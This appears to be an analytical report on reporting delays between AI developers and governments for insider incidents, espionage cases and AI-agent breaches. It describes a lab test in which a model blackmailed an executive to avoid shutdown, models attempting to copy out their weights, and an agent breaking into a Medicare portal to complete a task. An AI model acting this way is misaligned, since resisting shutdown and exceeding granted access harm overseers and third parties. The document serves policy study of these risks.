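# How quickly governments and AI developers tell each other about insider threats, breaches and espionage

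## What counts as an insider incident, and how to measure sharing

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have unreleased models, training code and leadership plans that other people want to steal. Governments treat some of these thefts as a matter of national security. Developers and governments usually learn about different parts of the danger. A developer sees unusual logins, copied files, or an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser) doing something nobody asked for. An intelligence service may hear from a source abroad that a foreign state is trying to recruit the developer's staff. Whether anyone can stop or limit the harm depends on how quickly the two sides share what they know, and how much of it they share.

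Measuring this takes some fixed terms, because newspapers, statutes and security manuals use words like "insider" and "breach" in several senses.

### Three ways to misuse granted access

A standard American definition comes from *Defining Insider Threats*, a guidance page from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. Insider threat is the potential for that person to use the access to harm the organisation. Malice is not required, so the definition covers a clerk who mistypes an email address as well as a spy. It also includes contractors and vendors, not only employees.

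An insider incident occurs when someone or something causes or attempts harm using access that the organisation granted, while an insider threat is the possibility of such an incident. The words "or something" extend CISA's definition, which refers to a "person", to include software.

The most familiar case is a human insider, whether an employee, contractor or partner, who misuses their access for a state, a competitor or personal gain. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that in October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

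An outsider can also break in using an employee's access. In July 2026, security researchers at the firm Hacktron exploited a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's discussion forum and collected login tokens, the digital strings that keep a user signed in. Some of the tokens belonged to OpenAI employees and worked on ChatGPT and the company's private code store. According to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, the researchers proposed one harmless edit in the code store as proof, stopped, and told the company. Anyone who copies the weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, has the model, but people familiar with the code store did not think it held any.

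Strictly, nobody had granted Hacktron access, but security practitioners often count such break-ins as a "compromised" kind of insider incident, alongside malicious and negligent ones. This is practical because a company may not know on the day of discovery which kind it has. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) quotes the security chief of the identity-management firm SailPoint, who says malice, error and a hijacked account are hard to tell apart when the credentials are genuine. Some cases never fit neatly into one category. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that members of a private Discord channel reached the restricted Claude Mythos model in April 2026 using the credentials of a fellow member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic.

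An AI agent incident is an event in which a developer's own AI system, acting over many steps, does something unauthorised inside or outside the company. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal. The agent was an insider to OpenAI, since it ran on the company's machines with tools the company had given it, but an intruder to the Australian government. A company whose agent has broken into somebody else's system has to report itself, whereas a company that finds a spy among its staff can call the police as the victim.

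### Why some analysts class misaligned AI as an insider

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues most directly that an AI model can be an insider threat. The memorandum, from the testing organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, reduces the official US definitions to two elements: the insider has authorised access, and the insider takes actions that can do damage, intentionally or not. Because the definitions do not require bad intent, the argument does not depend on whether models have intentions. Models already have authorised access, including on classified US military networks. In laboratory tests, they have also leaked information, blackmailed, sabotaged work and tried to copy out their own weights, all of which have counterparts in the manuals on human insiders. By this argument, a misaligned model, meaning one whose behaviour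 departs from what its developers or users intended, is "functionally indistinguishable" from a human insider. But most existing rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so the programmes built on them may not cover AI models.

The second element is weaker, because much of the evidence for it comes from staged scenarios. Pistillo and colleagues caution that conduct in an adversarial test does not show what a model will do in ordinary use. In the best-known test, Anthropic's of June 2025, researchers gave the model Claude control of a fictional company's email. Claude found that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. Most of the 16 models in the wider trial showed some tendency to blackmail. By May 2026 Anthropic was reporting a blackmail rate near zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*,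 Graves (2026), who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, a military college, argues that a model with access, a task and some discretion occupies an "insider-like position" whatever its current blackmail rate, because the institution cannot easily see what it does with that trust.

Graves also limits the category to AI systems that have trusted access, some discretion, and influence over what the institution sees or believes. This excludes a model that invents an answer, which is an accuracy problem, and one that outsiders reach through a software flaw, which is a cybersecurity problem. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) similarly attributes the risk to autonomy, because an agent with valid credentials can alter records or move data over long periods while each step looks legitimate.

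CISA revised its insider guide in September 2026 for the first time in six years. SecureWorld found that the guide's AI material covers the use of AI to deceive employees but leaves out AI agents as insiders themselves.

For reporting purposes, the comparison between AI models and human insiders fails in three ways. First, the motives differ. Investigators who catch a human insider ask who paid or pressured that person, and a government may have the answer in its files. Models, as Graves notes, do not betray for money, ideology, coercion or ego, so there is usually no such person to look for. Second, there is nobody to arrest. A human case naturally goes to the police, and a planned arrest can then give both sides a reason to stay silent. Third, the developer can pause an agent.

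The last difference, and the most important for timing, is how much gets recorded. Much of what a human insider does leaves no trace, whereas a developer can log every step its agent takes, then copy the model and run it again. In principle the developer could tell a government almost at once what happened and how, but somebody has to read the logs first. OpenAI documented the Medicare breach almost two months after it happened, in a review spanning "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The developer's logs also cover only its side of the connection, so the owner of the other system has to check them against its own logs.

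These differences are smaller when a person is behind the agent. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compared an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, with the insider guidance of Britain's National Protective Security Authority. The safety case had left out an AI that influences employees and an AI that gives an outside party access to the company's systems. In either event, there may be a human with a motive who could be arrested.

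### The chain of dates

An incident has up to seven dates, from the act itself to its coverage in newspapers. The table defines them and illustrates them with an invented case in which an engineer steals code from an AI developer.

| Date | Meaning | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | The act takes place | 2 March: the engineer copies training code to a personal account |
| Discovery | Someone at the company recognises that something is wrong | 20 March: an analyst notices the transfer |
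| Attribution | The company works out who or what did it | 27 March: investigators identify the engineer |
| First report | The company first tells any government body | 3 April: the company emails a public cybercrime inbox |
| Receipt by someone able to act | The report reaches officials with the power and knowledge to respond | 10 April: counter-espionage officers read it |
| Onward sharing | The government tells an ally or another likely target | 1 May: the officers warn an allied service |
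| Publication | The public learns of it | 15 June: a newspaper runs the story |

Notification delay is the time from the company's discovery of the theft to its first report to a government body. In this case it ran from 20 March to 3 April, or 14 days. Escalation delay is the time from the report's arrival at a government body to its reaching officials who can act on it, which took another 7 days, until 10 April. The company had already taken 18 days to notice the theft. Officials who could act on it therefore learned of it 39 days after it happened, and 14 of those days were due to the company's delay in reporting. A newspaper reader who knew only that the theft happened in March and became public in June would count 105 days of secrecy and might blame the company for all of them.

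Completeness is how much of what the sender knows about an incident reaches the recipient, including who did it, what they took or damaged, how they did it, and how far the harm has spread. Suppose that on 3 April the company knows the engineer's name, which code the engineer took, and by what route, but not whether anyone else has opened the files. Its email describes the code and the route but omits the name, so the company has shared two of the three things it knows. Leaving out the spread of the files does not count against the company, because it doesn't know whether they have spread. This tally is crude, since the missing name may be worth more to a counter-espionage officer than the rest of the email, but it distinguishes withholding information from not having it.

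The dates may fall in a different order, and some of the events may never happen. A company can report a theft before it knows who did it, or learn of the theft from the government. People can also disagree about who counts as "able to act". In the Medicare case, officials took the portal offline five days after OpenAI's email arrived, and the prime minister's office heard after nine days. The escalation delay is therefore five days if the action is a technical fix, or nine if it is a political decision.

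Laws add one more date, that of the reporting trigger, which is the event or state of knowledge that starts a legal deadline. How a law words the trigger can matter as much as the length of the deadline. If the deadline in the invented case ran from attribution instead of discovery, the company could legally report a week later.

### Who tells whom

Information moves in three directions. Companies report incidents to governments, sometimes under a safe harbour, which gives those who report legal protection such as immunity from suit or a bar on using the report against them. Governments give companies threat intelligence, which is information on who is attacking, how they attack and whom they target, so that targets can defend themselves. Governments also share intelligence with one another, usually subject to originator control, the rule that a recipient may not pass intelligence on without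 the consent of the service that supplied it. That rule can block a warning to a company. For example, the invented officers' ally would need consent before alerting an AI developer on its own soil.

The same measures apply no matter who is warning whom. When a security service detects a plot against a developer, the delay runs from the service's discovery until the warning reaches someone at the company who can revoke an account or search a room.

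The usual government recipients of a company's report differ from place to place:

- In the United States, the FBI takes suspected espionage and theft, and CISA takes cyber incidents.
- In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre handles cyber incidents, while the National Protective Security Authority, part of the security service MI5, advises on insiders.
- In the European Union, the Commission's AI Office deals with serious incidents involving the most capable models, national response teams with cyber incidents, and each member state's own security service with spies.
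- In Australia, the Australian Signals Directorate and the National Cyber Security Coordinator deal with cyber incidents, and the AI Safety Institute advises on AI.

A company that picks the wrong door adds to the escalation delay even if it reports on the day of discovery.

### Delay and withholding

Withholding is a decision to share only part of the information or none of it. Delay comes from slowness or uncertainty, and the information eventually arrives. Companies are slow mostly because they want to be sure of the facts before they call anyone, while governments are slow mostly because a report sits in an inbox or gets a low priority. Companies withhold information to protect their reputation, their secrets and their position in any later lawsuit, and governments do so to protect sources, methods and open investigations.

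From outside, delay and deliberate withholding look alike until the company reports the incident, and even then its own explanation may be the only evidence. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI attributed the gap between finding the Medicare breach and reporting it to "validating and investigating the facts". That explanation describes a delay, and only internal emails or testimony could show whether anyone had also decided to wait.

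Checking the facts first makes a report more complete but delays it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned it is "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Sending an incomplete first report and then a second avoids most of the trade-off, provided the recipient does not treat the first as complete.

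A sender can also tell one audience about an incident and withhold it from another. OpenAI told its employees in April 2023 that a hacker had got into its internal messaging systems, but the public found out from the New York Times more than a year later, as Fortune (2024) noted. The publication date does not show when, or whether, a government found out.

### Why public cases mislead

Nearly everything known about these delays comes from incidents that became public, and whether an incident becomes public depends partly on how the parties shared it. For example, suppose there are 100 insider incidents, of which companies report 20 to the police and keep 80 quiet. If all 20 reported cases lead to public charges and 2 of the others leak, 22 cases become public. The police were told about 91 per cent of those public cases, but only 20 per cent of all incidents.

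Criminal cases make companies look more forthcoming than they are, because a prosecution usually needs the company's cooperation. Scandals make them look less forthcoming, because the press covers long delays but may never hear of a breach that a company reported within an hour and a ministry quietly fixed. Classified warnings from governments to developers hardly ever become public. These biases may not cancel out, and nobody knows how large any of them is.

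The newest cases will also make discovery look faster than it is, because a count made in December 2026 can include an incident from that autumn only if someone found it within weeks. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, which may add older incidents to the count.

The number of hidden cases is probably large. Industry research cited by SecureWorld found that 77 per cent of organisations had lost data through insiders in the previous 18 months, about a fifth of them more than 20 times. Most of these losses were presumably due to carelessness, and the research gives no separate figure for AI developers. Still, the public record for AI developers contains a few dozen incidents at most. Researchers can use those cases to establish that a delay of a given length has happened and at which step in the reporting chain it arose, but not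 to calculate an average delay.

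## Human insiders at AI companies: when the authorities were told

Court records give dates for three cases involving engineers at OpenAI or Google. In the two prosecutions with the best records, the FBI was searching a home or making an arrest within ten days of the company finding out what had happened, though in one of them Google took nineteen months to find out. A fourth incident, a break-in at OpenAI in 2023, never reached a court. OpenAI's leaders decided they did not need to tell the FBI, and most of what outsiders know about the incident comes from employees who talked to reporters.

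### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national and US permanent resident, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. On 30 September 2026 the company's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of the television in a conference room that executives used for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and a court unsealed the criminal complaint on 13 October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors have charged him with one offence, using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, a Chinese report on the hearing.

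Prosecutors allege that between 17 August, six weeks before the discovery, and 16 September, Alfozan used an internal AI tool to ask about meeting rooms, their availability and where outside partners usually met OpenAI staff. Those dates come from Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, an Israeli report on the court papers. In September someone also used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask how to build a continuous recorder, trigger it by speech and encrypt its memory card. OpenAI had the questions about rooms on its own systems the whole time, but nobody seems to have found them suspicious. That is understandable, since engineers look up meeting rooms every day and the queries are suspicious mainly when considered together with a hidden microphone.

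The bugging may have lasted longer than the first reports suggested. OpenAI concluded that the recorder was planted around 28 September, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device had booked one-way ticket*, and prosecutors adopted that date. That would mean the company found the device in two days. But in a filing of 23 November, covered in The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026), prosecutors described dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations at OpenAI "throughout September 2026". Either another recorder was running before 28 September, or the one behind the television was planted earlier than OpenAI thought. Alfozan's phone held photographs of at least one other concealed recorder, which fits the first explanation. In either case, somebody was probably recording meetings for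 about three weeks before a security sweep found anything.

OpenAI said that it had used its own models to trace the device to an employee and had "referred the matter to the FBI", but its statement, carried by The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), did not date the referral. The referral must have come no earlier than 30 September and no later than 8 October, because on 8 October Justice Department lawyers asked the court to keep the complaint and the arrest warrant sealed, according to News' *Former OpenAI engineer booked flight to Saudi Arabia before arrest* (2026). The notification delay was therefore between zero and eight days.

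OpenAI did much of its own investigating during that window. The conference room had no camera when the device was planted, so OpenAI installed one, and on 5 October it filmed Alfozan looking behind the television. The same day, staff opened an unattended bag in another room and found his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder. If OpenAI waited until it could name a suspect, it probably called the FBI around 5 October or later. If it called on the day of the sweep, agents may have influenced the decision to install the camera. OpenAI dismissed Alfozan on the day of his arrest, which suggests that the company and the FBI were coordinating by then, but doesn't show when they started.

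A slower referral could have let Alfozan leave the United States before he was arrested. He, his wife and another family member had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, three days after the arrest, and prosecutors pointed out that the United States has no extradition treaty with that country, according to Khaleej Times' *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026). His lawyers dispute that he was fleeing. He had arranged two months of parental leave from October and had a US citizenship interview on 6 November. But his wife told FBI agents that she and their son were moving back for good and that her husband eventually meant to follow, according to The National. Whatever he intended, a two-month internal review like the one that preceded OpenAI's report of the Medicare breach would have ended long after the flight.

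OpenAI could not have told the FBI much about what the recorder had picked up. Its investigators recovered no files from the memory card, whose contents appeared to be encrypted. On 13 October it told the public that it had no sign that Alfozan had improperly obtained model weights, source code or customer data. Six weeks later prosecutors had hundreds of audio files from his personal computer, AI-generated transcripts sorted by date and subject, signs that he had uploaded some recordings to Dropbox, and a photograph of a confidential term sheet for a partnership with another company. OpenAI had no power to search that computer, so a longer internal inquiry would probably have added little to its first report. It would also have left the recordings on the computer and in the cloud, where Alfozan could have copied or deleted them.

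Government officials who had met with OpenAI also had reason to want to know about the bug. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that prosecutors wrote in a memorandum of 18 October that OpenAI executives had met government officials "in that very room" in the days around the installation. By November investigators had also found, among more than 160 hours of audio, at least one recording of a meeting between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which cites the Financial Times. It is not clear whether OpenAI or the FBI warned either group, or when. An official who knew on 1 October that a conversation might be on tape would have had nearly two weeks before the newspaper reports of 13 October to change a negotiating position or check what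 else had come up in the room.

Prosecutors and Alfozan's lawyers still disagree about what he was doing. Prosecutors say he often exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him for an AI venture in the kingdom, and that he searched internal records about OpenAI's meetings with Saudi officials. They wrote in October that he might have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government, or both. His lawyers describe him as an over-curious tinkerer and deny he has covert ties to the Saudi state. In mid-November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, ordered Alfozan's release on a $1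 million bond with a GPS ankle monitor. The judge said there was no spy story before the court "right now". At the same hearing a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for more time.

### Linwei Ding's uploads from Google

Linwei Ding wrote software for the data centres in which Google trains its AI models. According to the indictment of March 2024, he got files past the company's monitoring by copying text from Google's source files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDF files, and uploading those from Google's network to a personal cloud account. The uploads ran from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. During that year he spent months in China, where he helped one start-up raise money, and he went on to found another. When the US Justice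 Department announced his arrest, it said he had taken more than 500 confidential files.

Google noticed none of this at the time. It became suspicious in December 2023, when Ding, again in China, uploaded more files to a second personal account. On 8 December he told a Google investigator that he had saved them as evidence of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted any company material in his possession. He did not mention the earlier uploads. On 14 December he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned.

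On 29 December Google learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing the month before as chief executive of his own AI company. It cut off his network access, locked his laptop remotely and reviewed his activity logs, where it found the year of uploads. Security footage showed that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office door, which made him appear to be at work while he was in China. FBI agents searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

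The indictment gives no date for Google's referral, but Google must have made it by the time of the search. Counted from 29 December, the notification delay was at most eight days, and in practice less, because agents need time to write a warrant application and get a judge to sign it. Counted from 8 December, it could have been as long as 29 days. The right starting date depends on what counts as discovery. By 8 December Google knew that an employee in China had moved company files to a private account, which was enough to recognise that something was wrong. But the employee, who had worked there for more than four years, had given Google an explanation and a signed assurance. Few companies would call the FBI at that point, and the FBI might not welcome a call about every such upload.

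Both figures are small compared with the time Google took to notice. There were 587 days between the first upload and 29 December 2023, over seventy times the longest possible gap between that date and the search. A legal deadline for reporting, however short, would not have shortened those 587 days if it started to run at discovery. Better monitoring might have, since the information was in Google's logs all along and the company found it within days once it knew whose logs to read.

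Agents arrested Ding on 6 March 2024, two months after the search, and the Justice Department announced the charges that day. Prosecutors brought the case through a technology-theft strike force that the government has since disbanded. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison.

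### The engineers accused of sending files to Iran

Four months before Google questioned Ding, its security systems had flagged another engineer, Samaneh Ghandali. In February 2026 prosecutors charged her, her husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, and her sister, Soroor Ghandali, with stealing trade secrets and transferring them to places including Iran. Soroor had also worked at Google, and Khosravi worked for a different chip designer. The secrets concerned security and cryptography in phone processors, so the case is more relevant to how a leading AI developer handles a suspected insider than to the safety of its AI models.

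According to the indictment, Samaneh Ghandali sent hundreds of files out of Google through a messaging platform. Google detected the activity and revoked her access, and in August 2023 she swore in an affidavit that she had not shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. In December 2023, the night before she and Khosravi travelled to Iran, she allegedly took about two dozen photographs of his work screen, which showed his employer's secrets.

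In announcing the charges, the Justice Department did not say when Google had reported to the FBI, so it is unclear whether the FBI could have warned Khosravi's employer before the photographs were taken. If Google called in August 2023, the FBI had about four months to do so, and either it gave no warning or the warning did not prevent the photographs. If Google called after December, nobody outside Google could have warned anyone in time. About thirty months passed between detection and the charges. Part of that time was presumably spent building a case, which can involve leaving suspects undisturbed.

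In both Google cases, the company began by getting a signed statement from the employee, and both statements were false if prosecutors are right. Most people who move files to a private account are probably careless, and a signed statement settles those cases with little effort. But it also alerts a real thief that somebody is looking, and Ding booked his flight within a week of signing.

Twitter managers confronted an engineer, Ali Alzabarah, on 2 December 2015 about his unauthorised access to user accounts and placed him on leave, after which he went to Saudi Arabia, according to Courthouse News' *Man Accused of Helping Saudi Arabia Spy on Twitter Critics*. Prosecutors accuse him of looking up the private data of more than 6,000 users for Saudi officials. They did not file charges until November 2019, and he was still at large when a colleague accused in the same scheme pleaded not guilty.

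Alfozan's prosecutors cited Alzabarah's departure when they argued against bail. OpenAI had avoided a similar departure by quietly watching Alfozan until agents were ready, but this kept a suspected eavesdropper on the payroll for up to nine more days. The comparison suggests that a company that suspects a spy should call the police before it talks to the employee. That advice is harder to follow when the company has seen only one odd upload and cannot tell a spy from someone padding a portfolio.

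### OpenAI's unreported break-in of 2023

OpenAI, by contrast, did not tell the FBI about the hacker who got into its internal messaging system in 2023. The hacker was an outsider, and how they got in is not publicly clear, so this was an insider incident only if they used an employee's account. It is included here because it is the only known case in which a leading developer considered telling the FBI and chose not to.

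OpenAI's leaders told employees and the board about the breach in April 2023. Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024), a Hungarian article that draws on two people familiar with the incident, gives their reasons for going no further. They did not tell the public because the hacker had not touched the data of users or partners. They did not tell the FBI or any other police force because they believed the hacker had no links to a foreign government and therefore saw no risk to national security. US law puts no general duty on a company to report a theft of its own secrets, so the leaders could decide for themselves. The press reported the breach in July 2024, about fifteen months after the leaders told staff.

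The weak part of OpenAI's reasoning was its justification for not telling the FBI. The company concluded from its own evidence that the hacker had no ties to a foreign state, and so did not ask the FBI, which was best placed to check. Counter-intelligence agencies have sources that no company has, such as intercepted messages, informants and records of earlier break-ins elsewhere. OpenAI's leaders may have been right about the hacker, and nothing published since shows that they were wrong. In October 2026 the company called the FBI about Alfozan without first establishing whether he was working for anyone, and more than a month later prosecutors still could not say that he was.

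Some employees objected at the time, and several feared that China or another state had been after the company's newest technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, told the company's leaders that they were not doing enough to keep foreign actors out. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", and after the break-in he shared it with some board members, three people told Reuters for an investigation that NDTV carried in 2026. OpenAI dismissed him the following spring. He says the security complaint was the real reason, which the company denies.

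In the same investigation, Reuters reported that the hacker took details about GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, which made the original decision more consequential. OpenAI responded that the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. Both statements can be true, since Slack was one of the places where OpenAI kept much of its research documentation.

### Warnings from staff about OpenAI's security

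OpenAI staff had raised security concerns with top executives and the board before the break-in, and even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, also argued publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition punishes the slower company.

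One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and disorder once gave some protection, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. Three of the people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, such as the sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) where researchers try out new models. Employees often modified those tools, and nobody consistently tested the changes.

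Such open access slows discovery, because a spy who reads widely looks like any other curious engineer. It also makes the eventual report less complete, because the company has trouble telling the FBI what a spy took if that person could read nearly everything. OpenAI may not be the only company with this problem. In late October 2026 a security start-up, Cathedral Systems, said it had broken into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic described the data in milder terms, mentioning business contacts and basic account records.

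Reuters' sources are anonymous, and people who leave a company over its priorities are not neutral about them. OpenAI disputes the general picture. It says that it keeps its most sensitive work, including model weights, outside the shared repository and under strict controls, that it has restricted access to sensitive research, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly, which suggests that it did not always do so. One of Reuters' sources says that an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security in August 2026, which also suggests that security had needed more attention. The move came at least a month before anyone found the recorder, but after OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The hack may have done more than years of memos to prompt it.

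None of these warnings was an incident, so none belongs on the chain of dates. Employees gave them to executives and directors. A government would usually learn of such weaknesses only after someone had exploited them and the company had noticed and reported it.

### Three dismissals and a disputed label

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, at about the time its security staff were looking for the owner of the recorder. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes the company as saying that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". If they did, they arguably count as human insiders. All three reject the accusation and say OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers.

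The dispute is mainly about what the three safety researchers fired by OpenAI were allowed to tell METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of AI models. OpenAI had let METR examine internal records of the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak was its main technical contact with the evaluators. He wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI had told him verbally, without details, that it fired him because of how he communicated with METR. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (Indian Express, 2026) quotes his post and the company's reference to a "significant breach of trust". Balesni said he had never shared the company's intellectual property. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the Wall Street Journal had heard that the three were suspected of passing confidential information to an outside safety organisation. OpenAI replied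 that the misconduct went further, and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right because OpenAI has not disclosed the details. The company had used similar language in 2024, when it dismissed Aschenbrenner and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they were supposed to have leaked.

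If companies decide which departures to record as insider incidents, the total will include the departures of some people whom others would call whistleblowers. METR's access to OpenAI's records and staff helped outsiders learn how large the Hugging Face incident was, but Wang warned that employees would now be afraid to work closely with groups like METR. If she is right, OpenAI's future accounts of what its agents have done will depend more on what its management chooses to disclose.

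### The delays side by side

| Case | From the act to discovery | From discovery to first report | From discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI recorder, 2026 | 2 days for the device found; about 3 weeks if counted from the earliest recordings | 0 to 8 days | 13 days |
| Ding at Google, 2022–24 | 587 days, counting discovery as 29 December 2023 | At most 8 days from 29 December; at most 29 days from 8 December | 68 days from 29 December |
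| Ghandali and Khosravi, 2023–26 | Unclear | Unclear | About 30 months |
| OpenAI break-in, 2023 | Unclear | OpenAI chose not to tell the FBI | About 15 months from the announcement to staff |

In the two cases with short reporting delays, unlike most incidents, the suspects held one-way tickets out of the country. The FBI acted one to three days before Ding and Alfozan were each due to leave. It isn't known when Google or OpenAI learned of the tickets, but Google at least knew that Ding had resigned and would be gone within days. A company has far less reason to hurry when it finds a careless contractor, or a thief who plans to stay in California. These two cases don't show that AI developers usually take eight days to report, because waiting another week would probably have meant losing the suspect.

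The dates also come from people with an interest in them. Prosecutors rely largely on the company, which is the victim and their main witness, for their account of how the theft was discovered. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, so both benefit if the company's security appears to have worked. These incentives don't suggest that anyone has falsified a date, but they make it likely that an indictment will leave out a first vague suspicion, or an alert that an analyst closed without action, unless the defence uncovers it. OpenAI's two-day figure came into doubt after about six weeks because of the contents of a laptop.

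Even so, a few prosecutions are enough to answer some objections to fast reporting. OpenAI and Google both went to the FBI before they knew the full extent of the loss, and OpenAI did so before anyone knew who, if anyone, the suspect was working for. Neither referral spoiled the investigation or became public before the FBI was ready. A company that says it must finish its own inquiry first would have to explain why its case is different. Sometimes it could, for instance if it had no suspect and doubted that anything had happened.

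The cases offer almost no evidence about whether, or how quickly, the government tells AI developers about insider threats. The FBI acted quickly on Alfozan and on Ding, but the charges do not show whether it already had information about either man or whether it warned other AI developers afterwards. The companies, the agency and the courts are all American.

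## AI agents that entered outside systems: when governments were told

OpenAI and Google called the FBI about engineers they suspected of theft. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also had to decide whom to tell about their own AI agents, which had acted without authorisation on other organisations' computers. The affected organisation may not know that anything has happened. The best record of how news of such an incident is passed on comes from Australia. On 23 November 2026 Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach of the Medicare statistics portal. Senator Fatima Payman had asked for them.

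### Ninety-two days in the Medicare case

Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, published totals for health spending and drug subsidies on the portal. In June OpenAI was testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards on its public products. According to OpenAI's account, much of which Gibson (2026) reprinted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, one test question asked how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The agent had trouble finding the answer, and at about 4 or 5 am on 19 June, eastern Australian time, it got into parts of the portal that were closed to the public. It was still 18 June in the United States, so many reports give that date.

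Information Age reconstructed the timeline from the tabled documents. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September. The agency's cybersecurity staff picked up the email about 36 hours later, at 2.12 pm on Friday 11 September, and began to test its contents after the weekend. On Tuesday 15 September they confirmed the flaw, told the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's digital intelligence agency, at 5.26 pm, and took the portal offline at 6 pm.

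The news took another four days to get from the agency to the top of the government. Garrett McDonald, the agency's security chief, briefed Gallagher's senior advisers at a regular catch-up on Thursday 17 September. On Saturday 19 September, Gallagher's office told the offices of the prime minister, the deputy prime minister and several other ministers. The AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard the same day.

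| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI had recorded the breach but not reported it | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Services Australia had the email but the prime minister's office had not heard | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

Slow discovery therefore accounts for nearly three-fifths of the 92 days, OpenAI's delay in reporting for just under a third, and the government's handling for a tenth. If the count stops when the agency took the portal offline, the government's share falls to less than six of 88 days. OpenAI's reporting delay could be longer than 29 days, because its team had written the breach down by 12 August but may have done so earlier. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August, though the one-day difference could be due to California's time zone.

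Press reports often give a delay of 84 days, counted from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone, the delay was 83 days. More importantly, the figure combines 54 days when OpenAI did not know about the breach with 29 days when it did.

### A breach reported as a software flaw

In a five-paragraph email to Services Australia, OpenAI wrote about a "security vulnerability", described some of what its model had read, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting. OpenAI sent the email to an address that the agency keeps for tip-offs from the public. The agency's guidance for people who spot weaknesses in its systems, *Report a cyber security system risk*, directs them to report cyber-attacks on a separate form on the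 ASD's website. If OpenAI had filled in that form, the ASD might have known on 10 September instead of 15 September.

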